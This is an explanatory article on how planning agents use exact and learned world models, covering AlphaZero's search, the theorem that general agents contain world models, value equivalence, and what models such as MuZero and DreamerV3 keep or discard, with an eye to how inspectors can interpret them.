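# Planning with compressed world models in large environments, and why these models are hard to interpret

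## Planning with exact rules and where it stops working

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by first predicting what the possible actions would lead to. An agent that plans needs a world model, which it uses to predict how its environment will change, especially in response to its own actions. In 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the concept back to him. A chess program's world model is easy to inspect because it consists of the rules of chess, written by a programmer. Many newer agents instead learn their world models from experience and represent each situation as a list of unlabeled numbers. Anyone who wants to know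 what such an agent predicts and plans has to work out what the numbers mean.

### The basic concepts in one position

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows a position from a match between two chess programs. White is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Black is Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Black has just moved the queen to f8, and White is about to make its thirtieth move. White has pawns on c5 and d4, and either can move forward.

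The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, it includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and which side may still castle. Because of the rules on draws, it also includes how often the position has occurred and how long it has been since a capture or pawn move. An *action* is a legal move, such as d4–d5. The *reward* is the number that training tries to maximize. AlphaZero receives it once, at the end of the game, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss. A *policy* is the rule or network that selects actions, here by giving each move a probability. The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from it, which in chess is the expected result. The world model is the rules of chess. Given this state and the move d4–d5, they determine a single next state, with the pawn on d5 and Black to move. A world model that applies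 the environment's true rules is an exact model.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero cannot play out every possibility, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that grows a tree of possible futures and searches the promising branches more. The root of the tree is the current position, and each edge is a legal move leading to another position. The search is almost unchanged from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes it in full. Each edge stores four numbers: a visit count N, a total value W, a mean value Q = W/N, and a prior probability P, which is a neural network's estimate, before any search, of how likely the move is to be the one to play.

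A round starts at the root and descends. At each position the search takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, a is the move, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that the network suggested, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

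For example, suppose the moves at the root have had 100 visits in total and c is 1. The move c5–c6 has P = 0.5, N = 60 and Q = 0.20, while d4–d5 has P = 0.2, N = 15 and Q = 0.25. U is then 0.5 × 10 / 61, about 0.08, for c5–c6, and 0.2 × 10 / 16, about 0.13, for d4–d5. Adding Q gives totals of 0.28 and 0.38, so the next round follows d4–d5, although the network initially favoured c5–c6.

The search continues down the tree, choosing moves for Black and White in turn, until it reaches a position whose moves are not yet in the tree. The program then runs its neural network once on that position. The network returns a probability for every move and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result. The search adds the position's legal moves to the tree as edges, setting each edge's P to the network's probability for that move and its N, W and Q to zero.

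The program then finishes the round by working back up the path. For each edge, it adds one to the visit count and v to the total, with v measured from the point of view of the player who made that move. If v is 0.41 for White, d4–d5 goes from a total of 3.75 over 15 visits to 4.16 over 16, and its Q rises from 0.25 to 0.26. AlphaZero ran 800 of these rounds for each move during training. After the last round, the program picks a move according to the visit counts at the root, and in match play it picks the most visited one.

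According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the search needs the rules to generate the position that follows a sequence of moves, determine whether the game is over, and score it if it is. The chess network spreads its probability over 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program uses the rules to set the probability of illegal moves to zero, so no impossible position can enter the search tree.

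### What an observer can read, and what stays opaque

Silver and colleagues show AlphaZero's search tree for the position at move 30 after 100 rounds of search, and again at each tenfold increase up to a million. Each diagram gives the ten most visited positions and their values. A chess player who knows nothing about neural networks can read these diagrams because each imagined position is a board, each edge is a legal move, and following the most visited move from each position gives the search's main line. For example, the search examines c5–c6, and the program eventually plays d4–d5.

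Even this has two limits. At 60,000 positions a second, a million rounds of search take about seventeen seconds, and a printout of ten positions from those million shows the favoured lines but almost none of the refutations that made the search abandon the others. The rules also determine exactly what a move does to the board, but not which move Stockfish will choose. The search uses the same network for Black's replies as for White's moves, so the preferred line is a forecast of how AlphaZero would play both sides.

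The network itself is opaque. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored quiet positions with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and an observer could look up how much each one contributed. AlphaZero's v comes from a deep network of the AlphaGo Zero type, which has 39 or 79 layers in its main stack depending on the version, and the output doesn't show why v is 0.41. Much of the playing strength comes from the network. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play Go without any search, always choosing the move it rated most probable, and measured an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. (A gap of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.) The rating without search is already close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The search also depends on the network for every P, and for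 every v except where a line reaches the end of the game. The tree shows which futures the program compared and what score each received, but it doesn't explain the scores.

### What makes an environment too large

Exact planning can work even when there are too many states to list. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10^47 states for chess and 10^71 for shogi, its Japanese relative, and AlphaZero mastered both games. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, and even the legal ones are too many to list. An exact model of Go can instead be a short procedure that turns one position and one move into the next position, which the search applies only where it looks. AlphaGo Zero's network input for a Go position, including the seven preceding positions, is 6,137 numbers.

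For planning purposes, an environment is large when the agent cannot obtain, store or run an exact model of it. This can happen for several reasons, which tend to occur together.

Sometimes nobody knows the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) point out that search like AlphaZero's needs given rules or an accurate simulator, and that messy real-world problems are hard to distil into either. Their own program, MuZero, learns a model instead. Writing the rules by hand has a poor record outside games. SHRDLU, a system from the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but handcrafted models like it did not scale to realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine. In a small environment, though, an agent could in principle learn the rules exactly from enough observation.

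Exact rules are also of little use to an agent that does not know which state it is in. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this situation with the standard formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process. The next state depends on the current state and the action, but the agent receives only an observation, which may reveal a small part of the state, so it must choose its action from its history of observations and actions. Go has a mild form of this problem. Its rules forbid certain repetitions, so the stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal, and AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also receives a few past positions. A robot in a house needs more than a few past camera frames, and its history grows without limit. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes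 that an agent facing infinitely many possible histories must compress them.

Planning with exact rules also becomes impractical when the simulator is slow. AlphaZero's 800 rounds of chess search took about 40 milliseconds during training, because simulating a chess move takes very little computation. With a simulator that needed one second per step, 800 rounds would take more than thirteen minutes for a single move, and AlphaZero's chess training ran to 44 million games. In the extreme case, an agent could know the true physics and starting conditions of its world and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this condition logical uncertainty.

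The same work describes an obstacle that neither more data nor a faster simulator would remove. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. Alexei acts on the game from outside, through a controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also part of it, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of her, as big as she is. AlphaZero is in Alexei's position when it plays chess. A program that trades shares is closer to Emmy, since its own orders move the prices it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant also give a harder case, in which a mapmaker must chart a road still under construction while the builders look at the map and build so as to contradict it, so that no map of any size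 can be accurate.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024) that this mismatch in size is the normal condition for learning agents. Amii (2023), the Canadian institute that hosted an earlier talk by Javed, describes the hypothesis as saying that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best policy or value function even with infinite data. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that making the agent larger does not remove the limit. They treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment, and show that whatever its capacity, it faces a partially observable process with infinitely many states. One environment that fits their definition is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black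 and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its immediate neighbourhood. The exact rules fit in a sentence or two, but an agent built out of those cells could know them perfectly and still have no room to run them for the whole grid.

This theorem concerns idealised, unbounded environments and doesn't establish how bad a small agent's approximations have to be. It also doesn't affect every task. AlphaZero's computers are part of the physical world, but nothing off the board changes what a chess move does. The limit matters most where the relevant part of the world is large or contains other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of the second case. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that considers every environment in a very broad class, but it is too powerful to belong to that class, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain a second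 AIXI.

### Three questions for an inspector

To interpret a planning agent, we need to know how it represents the current state, what outcomes it predicts for its possible actions, and which actions it plans to take, as encoded in the internal quantities on which its choice depends. For AlphaZero at move 30, these are a chess position, a tree of further chess positions, and d4–d5 with its most visited continuation. Demski and Garrabrant ask for something similar from agents too small to model their world in full. They write that such agents' "world-models should be made out of understandable parts", which is not true of learned models by default.

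An inspector who wants to know how a learned model represents the current situation finds a latent state, which is a list of numbers. This list usually makes fewer distinctions than a full description would, and training doesn't label the numbers. Suppose a household robot is about to knock a cup off a table and nobody can find the cup in its latent state. The right repair depends on whether the robot failed to see the cup, the model learned to leave cups out, or the cup is represented in a form that nobody has yet recognised.

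The agent's prediction of what happens next is also a latent state. The dynamics model, the part of the model that predicts the next state from a state and an action, can be applied repeatedly to its own output. This produces a rollout, a chain of predicted states that can't be read directly like positions on a chess board. The rules of chess guarantee that every position in AlphaZero's tree could really arise, but a learned dynamics model may predict states that could never arise, and small errors can build up from step to step. The inspector therefore has to translate the prediction and separately check it against what the environment does, because a prediction can be translated accurately and still be wrong.

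Intentions are partly easier to see. If the agent runs a tree search over its learned model, the actions at the root keep their names, and the visit counts show which one it is about to take. The purpose of the action is harder to see, because it lies in the future the agent expects the action to bring about, and the model represents that future in latent states. Other agents have no search tree or separate model, and use a single network to map observations to actions. A proof shows that sufficiently general agents must have learned a world model, but it does not show where in the network that model is or whether the agent uses it to plan.

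## Does a general agent need a world model?

When an agent has no separate world model, an inspector first has to find out whether it has learned one anyway. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model, and described mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them from activities that ran in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, instead of from modules that passed descriptions of the world to one another. Such a robot can avoid a chair by turning whenever a sensor detects something close. It doesn't need to record where the chair is, because it can sense the chair again at any moment.

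Brooks did not reject representation as completely as his reputation suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later reply to critics, in which he rejected traditional symbolic schemes and explicit goals inside the machine but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Since then, developers have trained model-free agents, which have no built-in world model, to handle a wide range of tasks. This could mean that Brooks was right, or that the agents learned a world model during training.

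### The 2025 theorem

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that knowledge.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, there is a probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. In the theorem, a world model is any set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error. The proof assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the true state and doesn't choose at random.

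The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be chained in order and joined by "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

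An agent in the theorem has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.5, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time. There are no conditions on how the agent was built or trained. From the choices of any such agent with n greater than 1, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability that satisfies

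|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

Suppose a door sticks, and an agent that pushes it gets through 70% of the time. An inspector who doesn't know this figure asks the agent to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The agent must also either show a green light first and then get through at most k times, or show a red light first and then get through more than k times. The lights don't affect the door, and any two actions could replace them. The agent can't satisfy both options, so its first action shows which one it is pursuing.

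The inspector asks again with different values of k. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of getting through at most k times | Chance of more than k times | Best first action | First actions allowed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red | red or green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green | red or green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green | green |

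An optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse half of the goal as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

The inspector needs only the first action each time, so the agent never has to push the door. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole table of transition probabilities. For each transition, the proof requires the agent to be good at only a small family of goals like these.

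### What the error bound allows

Each attempt at the door counts as two sub-goals (reaching the door and pushing it, then ending up in the right place), and the light adds one more, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. The estimate is then off by at most about 0.07 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0, or 0.10 when δ = 0.5. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this maximum error.

For rare events, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability itself. Suppose a certain arm movement knocks a cup off the table one time in a hundred. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the limit is about 0.014. In the either-or goals, the chance of no accident in fifty attempts is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so even an optimal agent bets on "at most zero accidents". It would make the same bet if accidents were impossible. On these goals, any probability below about 1.4% looks the same as zero. Guaranteeing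 an error of no more than 0.001 for this event would require an agent that is optimal on goals nearly 20,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions. Someone inspecting a robot for safety may be most interested in the rare ones.

The formula also implies that for any fixed δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even an agent that usually fails would need an accurate model if it kept the same failure rate on very deep goals. But real agents may be unable to do that. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose deterministically from the current state and the goal, without using their history. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that on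 some sufficiently deep goal. For these agents, the theorem can apply only up to a limited depth, which limits the accuracy it guarantees.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have a world model, even if it chooses perfectly. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce each outcome, and this doesn't determine how likely the outcomes are. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any choice of action is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The theorem that general agents need a world model applies to agents that can take on many new goals with several steps. It doesn't rule out a robot like Brooks's, which works without a world model by reacting to what it senses now and has a small fixed set of activities.

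### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

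Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful δ. The method still worked reasonably well. The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed at 0.04. With questions of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. Deeper questions reduced it to 0.031 for the experienced agents, but only to 0.155 for the inexperienced ones, because questions can't extract knowledge an agent doesn't have.

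This environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Their mean is 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. If the reported errors are averaged over all 2,000, as the paper's description indicates, then estimating every probability as zero would give an average error of 0.05. An average error of 0.031 is better than that, but the estimates are still imprecise.

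The agents were also model-based. Each had estimated a table of transition probabilities from its experience and used the table to plan. The algorithm had no access to the table, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from outside by asking questions about goals. It doesn't provide evidence that model-free agents have a model, so that claim rests on the proof.

### What an inspector gains

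The method needs only the agent's behaviour, so it could work on a system whose owner keeps the network's weights private. The same procedure applies to every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, whereas a probe has to be trained on the internal activity of one network.

The inspector needs a list of states before starting. To ask about the cup, someone must already have defined "cup at the edge of the table" as a state, and the agent must be able to accept goals stated in those terms. The method therefore can't reveal which distinctions the agent makes for itself. It also scales badly. With fifty attempts per goal, an efficient search for the switching point takes about six questions per transition, or around 12,000 for the small test environment. An environment with 625 states and 5 actions has almost two million transition probabilities, and a game like chess has far too many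 to ask about one by one.

Another difficulty is that the theorem is about the true environment and doesn't directly concern the agent's beliefs. The estimates are close to the truth because the agent is competent, so the guarantee doesn't apply where the agent is badly mistaken. But an inspector would especially want to know about such mistakes, for example a robot's belief that the cup can't fall. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. But this assumes from the start that the agent has a world model and that its choices closely fit that model.

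Without such an assumption, behaviour can be misleading. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. Suppose the robot keeps reaching across the table and knocking the cup off. Its failures alone don't show whether it predicts that the cup will stay put, or predicts the fall but is bad at finding another route.

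Finally, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. An agent could be an enormous table that lists the right first action for every state and goal. The inspector could query it about the door and get the same estimate of 0.65, although the agent only looks up answers and never predicts anything. The table contains the information about the door, which is enough for the theorem but doesn't mean that the agent has a world model it uses to make predictions. Evidence that some model-free networks do plan comes from studying their internal activity.

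### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers agents that see their whole environment and never act at random, which excludes most agents in large environments. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness makes the estimates worse. An agent could toss a coin between red and green every time and still achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, while revealing nothing about the door. The extended proof therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. With N attempts and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

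√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For P = 0.5 and fifty attempts, this comes to about 0.11 at δ = 0, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. At δ = 0.4 it is about 0.18, compared with 0.09.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that don't act at random. "At most k successes in fifty attempts" is short, but when the goal is written out as chains of sub-goals, its two halves together cover all 2^50 possible sequences of successes and failures. His version needs only two chains per goal, much like the simplified algorithm in the experiment. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting through a door in one attempt and failing to get through several times in a row. If P is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, and one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). Those two choices place P between about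 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the general bound from 2025.

The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded agent in a house might have the same goal of pushing the sticking door ten times. It can't find the door deliberately, but there is no time limit, so it will eventually make all ten attempts if it moves at random. Only its first decision, between red and green, takes any knowledge. To choose well, the agent has to know how often the door opens, even though it will never find out whether it succeeded.

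This works because the inspector states the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the environment's true probabilities. In the blindfold case, every outcome looks identical, so no such goal could depend on those probabilities. The extension therefore gives little assurance about an agent whose training depends only on its own camera images. Such an agent might model how the images change without modelling everything that causes them. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to balance success against speed, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

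### How a general agent can discard information

The theorem is compatible with the earlier point that an agent in a large environment can't represent all of it, because the agent has to know only what the goals it can achieve depend on. An agent that was competent at all deep goals about cups would have to know how cups behave, but an agent competent at a smaller range of goals could leave out whatever those goals don't depend on.

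*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this precise for agents that choose randomly, see only part of the state, and perform well on average over a set of tasks. Each task is a bet on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a household robot saw a cup earlier, near the edge of a table in one case and in the middle in another, and its current camera image is the same in both. If it reaches across the table, the chance of seeing the cup fall is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. If the robot's memory is also the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets when the cases are equally common. It could win 90% if it remembered where the cup was. An agent therefore can't do well on average on these bets unless its memory separates the two cases.

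If none of the robot's tasks depends on the cup, the robot loses nothing by forgetting where the cup is. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". His results also show that a task can require an agent to keep a distinction without revealing the exact probability behind it. For example, the best bet at even odds is the same whether the cup has a 60% or a 90% chance of falling. To recover the probability from the robot's behaviour, the inspector has to offer it a choice between betting on the fall and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat the offer with different lotteries. Varying k in the either-or goals serves the same purpose.

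An agent can also know some parts of an environment better than others. Lu and colleagues tested this in a 625-cell maze with an agent that planned using an incomplete learned model. They compared the agent's choices with the true transition probabilities and certified the transitions where the two agreed closely enough. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took a nearly optimal route to the key and then to the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An inspector could use the same procedure to find where an agent's model is reliable, but only where the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, are already available.

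## What a learned world model keeps and what it discards

Nayebi's point that an agent can discard whatever its tasks never test also applies to the training of world models. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on chosen predictions. This encourages the network to record facts that improve those predictions, while other facts can disappear without increasing the loss. Someone who knows the loss can therefore tell which facts training encouraged the network to record before examining the network itself.

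### MuZero's three networks

DeepMind's MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but learns its own model of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks that they train together:

- The representation network h turns the observations so far into a latent state: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
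- The prediction network f takes a latent state and estimates a probability for each action and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

To plan, MuZero encodes the current position as s₀, the root of the search tree. The search then works as in AlphaZero, except that g replaces the rules, f supplies the probabilities and values, and each node holds a latent state instead of a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 rounds of search per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

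Training uses stored games. Starting from some point in a game, the program encodes the observations and applies g five times, feeding in the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares its predictions with targets from the real game and adds up the errors:

L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to 5

Here uₖ is the reward the environment gave, and πₖ is the share of visits that the search gave each action at that point in the real game. The value target zₖ is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the reward collected over the next n steps plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. Each ℓ measures the error in one prediction, and the last term keeps the networks' weights θ small. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce these errors, so h learns to encode whatever helps g and f predict rewards, values and visit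 shares.

The latent state affects the loss only through the three predictions that the networks compute from it. No term in the formula compares s₁ with the real board after the move, or with the latent state that h would produce from that board. The same chess position could therefore have one latent state when MuZero predicts it during search and a different one when it arises in play. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

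### Value equivalence

MuZero can plan well with such a model because planning depends on rewards and values. A model is value equivalent to its environment if it predicts these correctly, whether or not it represents anything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this using a one-step update that many planning methods apply repeatedly:

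T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here v is any function that gives each state a score, A is the action that policy π takes in state s, and S′ is the next state. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The update replaces the old score of s with the expected value of the one-step reward plus the discounted old score of S′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if the update gives the same results in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

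This can leave much of the model undetermined. With eight states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 free numbers, because the eight probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. If a model must match the environment on one scoring function, for both actions in every state, that gives 16 equations and can leave 96 numbers free. Each further independent function removes up to 16 more. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model remains.

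A planner can find the best policy even with a model that gets some of the environment's behavior wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study models that give every policy the same value as the environment does in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They prove that the best policy in any such model is also the best policy in the real environment, and that there can be many such models. If part of the state never affects value, a model can make that part change in any way. For a small maze of four rooms, they picked one of these models at random and followed the real maze's best policy inside it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real maze, but the errors balanced out and the values were still correct.

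MuZero meets this standard only in part. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss lowers an upper limit on the model's value errors for the agent's current policy. But planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model gives correct values for every deterministic policy, so MuZero's model may be wrong about behaviour the agent has stopped trying.

Developers accept these gaps because a small model can't represent everything. In their 2020 experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models and found that training for value equivalence led to better policies than training to match the observed transitions, especially when the size limit was strict. But value equivalence allows a model to drop facts without requiring it to, so a large network may keep many that it doesn't need. An inspector can tell from the loss which facts could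 be missing, but has to examine the latent states to find out which ones are.

### A delivery robot with three facts

Suppose a delivery robot's world has three yes-or-no facts, giving eight possible states: whether a door is open, whether the light is on, and whether a person is standing in the corridor behind the door. Driving through the doorway earns 10 points if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. Taking the long way round always earns 6. Either choice ends the trip. The robot can also press a button that opens the door, which loses the robot 1 point. The light and the person don't change during a trip, and the developers have forgotten to penalise collisions.

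Of the door, the light and the person, only the door affects how much reward a sequence of actions earns. If the door is open, the robot should drive through for 10 points. If it is closed, the robot should press the button and then drive through for 9. A model can therefore merge the four open-door states into one latent state and the four closed-door states into another, with the button leading from closed to open. This two-state model has exactly the same rewards and values as the eight-state one.

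Suppose an inspector trains a decoder to predict whether someone is in the corridor. The decoder receives the same latent state for "door open, person there" and "door open, corridor empty", so it gives the same output for both. If a person is there half the time, whether or not the door is open, the decoder will be right half the time, and a larger decoder or more training data won't help. If people tended to leave the door open, the decoder could do better than chance, but only by using the door's position to predict whether someone is there.

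The developers then add a penalty of 20 points for hitting the person, so driving through an open door into someone earns −10:

| Door | Person | Best plan without the penalty | Value | Best plan with the penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | no | drive | 10 | drive | 10 |
| open | yes | drive | 10 | long way round | 6 |
| closed | no | button, then drive | 9 | button, then drive | 9 |
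| closed | yes | button, then drive | 9 | long way round | 6 |

To predict every reward correctly, the model now needs four latent states, and a decoder can find the person in them. The light still affects nothing, so the model can leave it out. The two situations with a person have the same value, so a model that only had to get the best plan and its value right could merge them too, even though driving earns −10 in one and 0 in the other. Whenever someone was in the corridor, a decoder would then be unable to tell whether the door was open.

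Adding the penalty to the reward isn't enough if the robot never meets anyone during training. MuZero learns from rewards the agent received, so in that case its loss would be the same with or without the penalty.

### How other designs differ

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world models on a spectrum from those that reproduce their observations to those that keep only what a task requires. MuZero is near the task end, while DreamerV3 is closer to the observation end because it has to reconstruct what the agent sees.

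In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train DreamerV3 to reproduce the current observation from its latent state, and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Before each new image arrives, the model also predicts the part of the latent state that it will compute from that image. One term in the loss improves this prediction, and another, with a tenth of the weight, makes the latent states easier to predict.

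According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the reconstruction term forces all the information in an observation through the latent state. But the term adds up errors over the whole image, so changes that affect more pixels tend to count for more. Switching on the light changes nearly every pixel in the delivery robot's view, so training strongly pushes DreamerV3 to record it even though it has no effect on reward. A person far down the corridor might cover 12 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, or 0.3%, so leaving the person out would add little to the error. *TaskSense* (2026) tries to correct this mismatch by filtering the image before it reaches the latent state, on the grounds that decisions usually depend on a small part of what the agent sees.

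DreamerV3's performance nevertheless depends mainly on reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues tested two altered versions on 14 tasks. In one, errors in predicting reward and value no longer shaped the latent states, and in the other, reconstruction errors no longer did. The second change hurt performance more.

DreamerV3 also uses its model differently from MuZero. It trains a policy network on 16-step rollouts simulated by the model, and that network then outputs each action directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning. An inspector can view the model's predictions as images, but there is no search tree to examine for any particular action.

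Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) left out the decoder in *TD-MPC2*, arguing that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. Their loss adds up errors in predicting the reward, the value and the model's own next latent state, which an encoder computes from the next observation. Unlike in MuZero, training pushes the imagined and observed versions of a state to agree. But both versions depend on the same encoder, so they can agree perfectly while leaving out the same facts. The two-state model of the delivery robot would satisfy this loss completely, because the door's next state depends only on its current state and the action.

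TD-MPC2 plans by sampling sequences of actions and rolling each one out in latent space. It scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the value of its last step, then samples new sequences around the best ones. After several rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

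### Learning without rewards

Some developers want a world model that they can use for many tasks, so they train it without rewards. Joint-embedding models learn by predicting latent states, with no decoder. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), the first term of the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latent state. The encoder could minimize this term alone by turning every image into the same latent state, which would make every prediction correct but the model useless. A second term prevents this by pushing the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. The encoder can satisfy both terms by recording features that vary between images and are easy to predict.

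Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies a similar idea to more than a million hours of internet video. The model sees a clip with parts missing and predicts the latent states of those parts. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this favours predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, over unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. The team then froze the encoder, so further training couldn't restore anything the encoder had learned to ignore. They used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how actions change the latent state. With this model, robot arms in two labs picked up and placed objects to match goal images.

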